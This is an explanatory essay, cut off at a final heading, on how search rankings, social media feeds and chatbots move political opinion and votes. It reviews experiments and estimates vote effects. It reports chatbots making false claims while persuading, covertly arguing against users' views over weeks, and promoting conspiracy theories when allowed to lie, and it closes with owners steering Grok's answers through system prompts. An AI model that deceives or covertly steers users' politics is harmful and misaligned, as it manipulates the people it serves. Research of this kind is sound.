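The 61% figure probably wouldn't carry over to expensive purchases. Salvi and colleagues studied a single session of about 11 minutes, in which people chose a cheap book without spending their own money. They also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone about to spend $1,500 on a laptop can read reviews, visit a shop or ask a friend.

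Other differences could make real steering more effective. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, while a company could promote whichever sponsored product suited the user best. Months of good advice might also make people more trusting, although a run of bad purchases could make them suspicious. None of these experiments lasted long enough to tell. But even a tenth of the measured effect, about 3 extra customers in every hundred, could be worth a lot to a laptop maker.

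## How far do search rankings and social media feeds move political opinion?

A search engine can promote a candidate by ranking favorable pages first, though it can't argue for the candidate as a sales chatbot argues for a book. A social media feed can rank posts in the same way. Researchers found the largest effects on political opinion when they rigged an imitation search engine. Experiments on real feeds have found smaller effects or none.

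### A rigged search engine

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people. They called their finding the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. So that participants would have no settled opinion, the experiments used Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies of both politicians, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to look the candidates up on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google that listed 30 real web pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

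Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages that most favored Gillard first and those that most favored Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a list that favored neither. The fourth experiment repeated this online with 2,100 Americans.

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election. It involved 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet voted and who knew the candidates well. Each saw search results that favored Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group.

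Epstein and Robertson found in all five of their experiments that candidates gained support when search rankings favored them. They concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some groups.

Search rankings influence opinion partly because people pay most attention to the first page. An analysis of about 300 million clicks found that 91.5% were on the first page of results. Epstein also argues that people learn to trust whatever is at the top because most searches are for simple facts, such as the name of a governor, and the right answer is nearly always there. In a later experiment, his group put the answers to simple questions in random positions, and biased political results then had less influence.

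### What "vote manipulation power" measures

The percentages in the paper are easy to misread. Epstein and Robertson measured "vote manipulation power" (VMP), which compares the number of people supporting the favored candidate before and after the search:

VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

Suppose that 40 of 100 undecided voters lean towards Gillard, and that 50 do after seeing search results rigged in her favor. The vote manipulation power (VMP) is (50 − 40) ÷ 40, or 25%, but her share of the vote has risen by only 10 percentage points. If 20 people had supported her at first, gaining the same ten voters would have produced a VMP of 50%.

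The published vote counts make it possible to work out the change in percentage points for each experiment:

| Experiment | VMP | Average rise in the favored candidate's share |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 48.4% | 22.1 points |
| San Diego, second | 63.3% | 27.9 points |
| San Diego, third | 36.7% | 16.2 points |
| Online, United States | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| India | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

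The American shifts are still very large, but the shift in India is much smaller. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Zweig puts it at 2 to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

In the India experiment, the vote manipulation power (VMP) comes close to 20% only after a questionable adjustment. Excluding 56 people who had supported the favored candidate before the search and abandoned him afterwards raises it from 10.6% to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine with detailed profiles of its users wouldn't show biased results to people likely to react against them. But they identified these 56 people after seeing their reactions, which a search engine would have to predict.

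The 80% figure is the VMP of one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The researchers divided participants by age, income, religion, marital status and other traits, and the VMP varied widely between groups. In India, it was 72.7% for unemployed men from the state of Kerala and −11.8% for conservative women. As Zweig points out, anyone who checks enough small groups will find an impressive number by chance. Yet *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, still describes the 2015 result as a shift of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

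Epstein and Robertson also used VMP to estimate how close an election between two candidates must be for a search engine to decide it:

largest margin it could overturn = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × VMP

Zweig objects that VMP doesn't belong in this formula because it is not the share of undecided voters who change their minds. She is right about what VMP means, but the formula still works if undecided voters start out evenly divided, because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, with 40 leaning toward each candidate. A VMP of 25% turns 40–40 into 50–30. That is a lead of 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, which matches the formula's result.

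With India's vote manipulation power (VMP) of 10.6%, the margin shrinks to about 0.8%. Even this estimate assumes every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates on the rigged search engine.

### From one search to a real election

In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung found that all 60 comparisons they counted across the five experiments went in the predicted direction, although they had expected the result to be statistical noise. They accepted that the ranking had an effect but doubted that one could learn much about voting from it.

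Critics' main objection is that the researchers told people to search, then immediately asked for their opinions again, so participants could reasonably assume they were supposed to use what they had just read. The rankings were also far more extreme than real ones, with nothing strongly in favor of the other candidate until the fourth page.

The effect also looks larger when candidates are unfamiliar. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who knew more. Participants had only a biography and a list of links, whereas real voters also see campaign advertisements, watch the news and discuss the election with relatives.

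Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may fade, perhaps within hours. They think it would more likely grow in a real campaign, because people would see biased results repeatedly for weeks. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later study by Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. That makes growth plausible, but nobody has tested it by following voters through a campaign with a rigged search engine, which would be unethical.

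The experiment in India is the best guide to a real election because its participants knew the candidates and were about to vote. But it measured what people said minutes after a search they had agreed to do. If undecided voters make up a tenth of the electorate, a shift of 2 to 4 points among them would change a candidate's overall share by 0.2 to 0.4 points. That could decide a very close race but not most elections.

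### Would voters notice?

In the first San Diego experiment, a quarter of the people who saw biased rankings showed signs of noticing the bias. In the third, the researchers disguised it by moving one page that favored the other candidate up to third place, and nobody showed signs of noticing. In the India experiment, only 0.5% did. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the results had bothered people, then searched the replies for words such as "biased".

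Noticing the bias didn't protect people from it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). The VMP was 67.9% for people who noticed the bias and 36.8% for everyone else. Those who noticed may have taken the ranking as a sign that the top candidate was better. Or the people who read the biased pages most closely may have been both the most persuaded and the most likely to notice the bias.

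The same study, which had 3,600 participants, found that explicit warnings helped:

| What people saw | VMP |
|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate the results favored | 22.1% |
| The banner, plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favored | 13.8% |

These warnings did more than the "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment, possibly because they told people which way the results leaned. The detailed version also led people to open more of the lower-ranked results. A company that rigs its rankings has no reason to add such warnings, so the researchers suggest that outsiders could supply them through a browser extension. They also report that only alternating the two candidates' pages, so that the list favored neither, removed the effect completely.

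*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another study by Epstein's group, found a VMP of 44.1% for biased results alone and 48.7% when a box with a written answer was added above the links. A difference that small could easily be chance, although people shown the box did open fewer links. The test dates from 2022, before Google put AI summaries above its results, and a box on a search page is a much weaker tool than a conversation.

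### Has Google done this?

*Search Engine Agendas*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, as saying that the company had "never ever re-ranked search results" to manipulate users' feelings on any topic, including elections. Singhal also argued that doing so would destroy people's trust in the company. Epstein acknowledged in the same article that there was no evidence of any search company trying to manipulate election results.

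Epstein later took a very different view, testifying in 2023 that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. His group records search results and other fleeting content from the computers of thousands of volunteers, and he uses his experiments to estimate how many votes such content could move.

Recording what real people see is a good idea because results can differ between users. But the estimates of votes depend on effects measured in the laboratory, which probably overstate real influence, and the recordings can't show why a ranking leans one way. Epstein and Robertson noted in 2015 that search engines rank pages partly by popularity, so a popular candidate may rise to the top without anyone at the company intervening.

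### Facebook's reminders to vote

A platform can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, by persuading some people to vote. On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million adults, encouraging them to vote and showing the faces of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 other people saw the message without their friends' faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

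In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect.

The researchers estimate that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. The indirect figure is less certain because the effect per friend was tiny and only just larger than chance would produce. But people plausibly follow their close friends' example, and Facebook friends who weren't close made no difference to voting.

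National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* describes users as taking part "unwittingly". AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) describes a second round in 2012 with twice as many people. In a separate experiment, published in 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics removed some emotional posts from the feeds of about 690,000 people for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that nobody had asked for their consent.

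A platform can therefore measure its influence more precisely than outsiders can, by testing it on people who don't know they are in an experiment. Facebook's researchers published these results, but a company that wanted to use such results to influence an election could keep them secret.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described how Facebook could sway an election with reminders to vote in *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014). Facebook can often guess people's politics from the pages they like, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could have the reminders shown only to likely supporters of his preferred candidate. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering". Each reminder would be honest and harmless on its own, and the other candidate's supporters, who would have the most reason to complain, would not see them.

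Selective reminders to vote could plausibly swing a very close race. If Facebook had reminded only the half of its users who favored one party, and had guessed their politics correctly, the direct effect would have been about 30,000 extra votes nationwide. Florida has roughly 6% of the population, so its share would be about 1,800 votes, more than three times George W. Bush's margin there in 2000. That would not change the result in a state decided by two percentage points. Zittrain offered no evidence that Facebook had tried this.

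### Turning a feed's algorithm off

An algorithmic feed shows posts it predicts a user will respond to, including many from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Comparing the two can show how the algorithm affects people's opinions.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved a sample of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

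That is fairly strong evidence that turning off Meta's algorithm during a campaign doesn't change people's politics. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm never influenced them, since they had already been using it, many of them for years.

### Turning it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

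The table shows how each switch changed the percentage of people holding a view or following an account, compared with similar users who did not switch. For policy priorities, it shows the change in the average share of Republican priorities that people chose.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that matter most to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
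| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on every measure. The changes from turning it off were all small enough to be due to chance. On the researchers' combined scales, turning it on shifted policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations, views of the Trump investigations by 0.08 and views of the war in Ukraine by 0.12. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it.

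That is a modest change, but seven weeks is a short time. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. These loyalties may change more slowly than opinions about the news. The study didn't measure votes, so it can't show whether anyone would have voted differently.

### Why turning it off didn't undo the change

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news outlets, which fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists and entertainers made up a larger share of the algorithmic feed.

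Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows a user posts from a conservative activist, the user follows the activist, and the activist's posts then appear in the chronological feed too. To test this, they checked what people would see on a chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched.

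This could also explain Meta's null result. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years already follows the accounts it recommended, so turning it off removes only part of its influence. Experiments in which people left Facebook, and so also stopped seeing posts from those accounts, fit this explanation. One in 2018 reduced polarization. Another in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

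The argument has a gap, though. The experiment turned the algorithm on for people who had chosen the chronological feed, and off for different people, who had chosen the algorithmic feed or never changed the default. It didn't test whether people whose opinions changed when the algorithm was turned on would keep those opinions after it was turned off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they acknowledge that the groups might differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as how much people like to be in control.

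The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. X's algorithm seems to have strengthened views people were already inclined to hold. The results may not apply to other platforms or to X today.

Changing a feed can affect how people feel about the parties if the change is narrow enough. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. The researchers' software used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy, and moved them up or down in the feed. This changed how participants felt about the other party, which switching X's whole algorithm on or off had not done.

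### A slanted feed doesn't prove a plan

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues can't show that Elon Musk had X's feed tilted to the right. He had owned the company for more than six months when they ran the experiment, and he publicly endorsed Trump about a year later. But they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

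A feed can favor one political side because it promotes posts that attract reactions. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. If conservative activists' posts attract more reactions than a newspaper's, such a feed will promote the activists, whatever its owner believes. This does not settle whether Musk ordered any slant.

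## How far can chatbots move political beliefs, and does the change last?

Unlike a search engine or a feed, a chatbot can argue with people, answer their objections and produce new evidence within seconds. When people sit down to argue with a chatbot, it changes their political opinions more than campaign ads or professional canvassers do, but most of the change disappears within months. When a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use, opinions hardly changed.

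### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The model then argued for the statement, typically for about nine minutes, and they rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation:

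effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Across all the versions they tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message from the same model moved people about three points less than a conversation did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but it was a smaller study and could easily have missed a gap of that size.

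Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much different changes added to the effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the user | 0.4 |

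The strongest of these is post-training, which a company controls for its own model. Others can get some of the same benefit cheaply. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

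Tailoring arguments to each user made them only slightly more persuasive, which was surprising. The researchers gave models the user's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but no method added more than a point. This weakens the fear that a chatbot could find the perfect argument for each person. It doesn't show what a controller could gain from another kind of targeting, choosing which people the chatbot argues with.

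The most persuasive models gave more facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models were less persuasive when told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to ask about the user's experiences and listen, than when told to be as persuasive as they could.

Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

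The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may include false ones just because it has run out of accurate ones.

The truth also has no reliable advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting it, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. So whoever controls a chatbot would have to work against some models' training to spread a false story, but not to spread a merely one-sided one.

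### Voters and candidates

People's views of politicians are harder to change than their views on policies, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to chatbots that supported a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. In the main American result, reported in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes.

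A chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris supporters by just over two points, according to Brewminate. The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland, and were between 10 and 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. One possible reason for the difference is that by 2024 most Americans had spent nine years forming an opinion of Trump, while few had given much thought to psychedelics.

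The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence here too. In all three countries, the ones that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

AEI puts the shift towards Harris at about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift is less dramatic than this comparison suggests, because ads have so little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that a campaign ad changes vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

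Newer models are also more persuasive than ads, though some more so than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This could have made some wary and led others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

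### Against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Participants chatted by text about a British policy issue without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and could win £1,000.

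| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

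The models' advantage was mostly speed. They sent messages of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the coached debaters matched them exactly.

Participants were bad at noticing when either kind of partner misled them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

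The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behavior. But choosing a president is a much bigger decision than donating part of a £1 bonus.

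### What is left months later

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. According to a summary of Lin's study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

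The effect shrank by 85% over ten months, but what remained was more durable than that loss suggests. If 40% of the effect had survived each month, the original 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰), yet people were still 1.9 points from where they would otherwise have been. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies and models. It suggests that most of a chatbot's influence disappears quickly and a small part lasts for a long time.

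Chatbots may also be better at weakening political views than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a model tried to do one or the other in conversations about people's existing views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but never more confident. Whoever controls a chatbot might therefore find it easier to make an opponent's supporters doubt their views than to make their own supporters more confident.

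### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These conversations were about politics from the start. A company that wanted to influence its users would have reason to be less direct, since people can close a chatbot that keeps campaigning at them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the hidden approach on 3,160 people. They randomly gave each person one of the following:

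- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's own view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

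The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, which came last, so its effect had less time to fade. A covert argument made in the second week had six weeks to fade. But if about 40% of an effect survives a month, fading can't explain a tenfold difference.

Perhaps the policy rarely came up. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and work emails, and someone could go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If only one person in ten discussed it properly, and each of them moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

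A small effect could also result from how few claims the chatbot makes. A chatbot helping with a household budget can slip in two or three remarks about taxes, but not 37. At 0.3 points per claim, three remarks would shift beliefs by about one point on a 100-point scale.

The arguments may also have been weaker because they had to stay hidden, just as the concealed sales pitch in the book-shopping experiment worked less well than the open one. Hiding the aim may weaken persuasion less when the subject is facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) changed one ingredient at a time in AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations still reduced belief when the AI had no instruction to persuade, but they reduced it less without facts.

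The average from the eight-week experiment fits all of these explanations. Other experiments help to separate them, because they made every participant engage with the subject on which the AI was slanted. In one from 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that suggested phrases favoring one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

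Chatbots with a hidden slant have had similar effects. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and their choices about a budget, even against their own party's position. Recognizing the bias gave people little protection.

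In 2024, Wise and colleagues tested three chatbots with 336 Americans. All three gave the same facts about defense spending, but one emphasized what else the money could buy, such as schools and health care, another argued for more spending, and the third was neutral. The two slanted chatbots moved people's spending preferences in the intended directions without making any false statements.

Some people moved the other way. Over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for more spending hardened their position, as did a third of the conservatives who talked to the one that argued for less. Such backfire is rare in larger studies of political persuasion, and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, so the finding needs replication. If it is replicated, a controller who pushed everyone in the same direction would lose some people as well as gain others.

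Together, these results suggest that the covert effect was tiny mainly because the topic rarely came up. When people did discuss the relevant subject with a slanted system, their opinions moved in a single sitting, even though nobody had told them of any attempt to persuade them. Subtlety probably matters too, since a mild slant seems to have little effect unless the model argues for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models had a clear effect when told to argue for a side, but none when they discussed the subject in their usual way.

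### From points to votes

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that experiments tend to merge. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Paying people to chat takes care of the first step, so any estimate of votes has to put it back:

change in the margin = number of voters × share who ask the chatbot about politics × surviving effect

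As in the search engine calculation, the result is a change in the margin between two candidates, assuming the people reached start out evenly divided.

In Georgia in 2020, about 5 million people voted for president, and Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes. Suppose one company had slanted its chatbot towards the losing candidate.

The low estimate assumes that 4% of voters ask this chatbot about the election, half of Pew's 8% for all chatbots. It also assumes that 15% of the 3.9-point effect found in the United States lasts, the share that remained in the follow-up after 5 to 10 months. The high estimate assumes that 20% of voters ask, and that a third of the 10-point effect found in Canada and Poland lasts.

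The covert estimate should use the share of voters who use the chatbot, rather than the share who ask it about politics. The one-point effect in the eight-week experiment was already an average over all users, including those who never mentioned the policy, so multiplying it by the share who ask about politics would adjust for those users twice. The share who use the chatbot might be a quarter of voters, if half use chatbots and half of those use this one.

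| | Low | High | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Share reached | 4% | 20% | 25% |
| Surviving effect | 0.6 points | 3.3 points | 1 point |
| Change in the margin | 1,200 votes | 33,000 votes | 12,500 votes |

An effect as small as the low estimate would not change the election result, one as large as the high estimate would easily reverse it, and one matching the estimate for covert influence would only just reverse it. So an effect that the researchers who found it call "little" could matter in a very close state if it reached every user.

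All three figures treat a one-point shift on an attitude scale as one extra vote per hundred people, but a shift in attitude doesn't always change a vote. Someone whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump, while someone who goes from 49 to 51 might not. A modest average shift can change a lot of answers when many people are near the middle, which may be why the open conversation about economic policy moved 21% of people on a yes-or-no question. In an American presidential race, however, most voters are far from the middle.

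The covert figure is the most doubtful, since it comes from a question about policy. In Lin's experiments, views of the American candidates moved about a third as far as views on the psychedelics measure. Reducing the covert estimate by the same proportion would leave about 4,000 votes, far fewer than were needed in Georgia. Even that estimate assumes that a chatbot could argue about a candidate for weeks without anyone exposing it.

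### Could small effects add up?

One reason for calm, Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), is that the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by the usual methods, which makes chatbots cheaper but not dramatically so. David Rand, one of the researchers on Lin's study, also calls getting people to engage with a chatbot a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

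Campaigns tried using chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "pretty against AI". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Between 10 and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than any of the laboratory conversations, but they were only about one in 400 of the voters targeted.

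Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because ads are not conversations and a four-point polling error can have many other causes.

Rival messages limit the damage further. Costello and colleagues found that when a chatbot had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, a later correction could undo the belief. Voters also hear from the other campaign, which can use its own chatbots to argue back.

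These arguments apply strongly to campaigns but less to whoever controls a popular chatbot. A campaign has to interrupt people, while hundreds of millions of people come to ChatGPT with questions. Two campaigns with similar tools may largely cancel each other out, but no opponent can reply inside a chatbot that someone else controls. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that, even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

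Whether daily use would make a small slant grow is harder to say. Suppose that one conversation a month adds 10 points, and that 40% of whatever has built up survives until the next. The total approaches a ceiling:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

Under these conditions, repeated persuasion increases the effect, but only up to a limit. The small part of the effect that lasts for ten months could accumulate further, unless people stop responding to arguments they have already heard.

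The eight-week experiment is the most direct test so far, and it found very little cumulative effect on beliefs. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary use gradually converts people, at least on a subject they seldom raise. The experiment doesn't show what would happen over several years, or on subjects that come up more often, such as immigration.

The timing of conversations with a chatbot may matter more than their accumulated effect. If the effect of a conversation falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 in less than a year, whoever controls the chatbot has little reason to start early. The same argument would have nearly seven times as much effect on the vote if people heard it in the last days of the campaign, when more of them are asking about the candidates and there is little time for anyone to correct what they hear.

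## Have the owners of AI systems steered political answers?

At least one owner has steered a chatbot's political answers. In 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, repeatedly promised to change political answers he disliked, and some of those answers then moved towards his views. Evidence about other companies is thinner. Many models lean left of center, but nobody has shown that their makers intended this.

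The table grades intent in the best-known cases. Intent is "documented" if the company admitted a deliberate change or the owner announced one. It is "plausible" if the circumstances suggest a deliberate change but nobody has proved it. A bias is "unintended" if an accident or side effect is the more likely explanation.

| Case | Where the slant came from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk, February 2025 | System prompt | Documented intent, by an employee |
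| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Documented intent, by an unnamed person |
| Grok's answers move right, summer 2025 | System prompt | Documented intent, by Musk |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | System prompt | Unintended |
| Grok looks up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Model's choice of searches | Unintended |
| Grokipedia favors the economic right | Articles written by Grok | Plausible intent |
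| X boosts Musk's posts, 2023 | Feed ranking | Plausible intent |
| Gemini draws Black and Asian Nazis, 2024 | Tuning of the image generator | Documented intent to show diversity, unintended errors |
| Many models lean left | Training | Unintended |
| GPT picks Democrats, October 2026 | Probably training | Unintended |
| Grok picks Republicans, October 2026 | Searches, perhaps hidden instructions | Plausible intent |

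### Two changes to Grok's prompt

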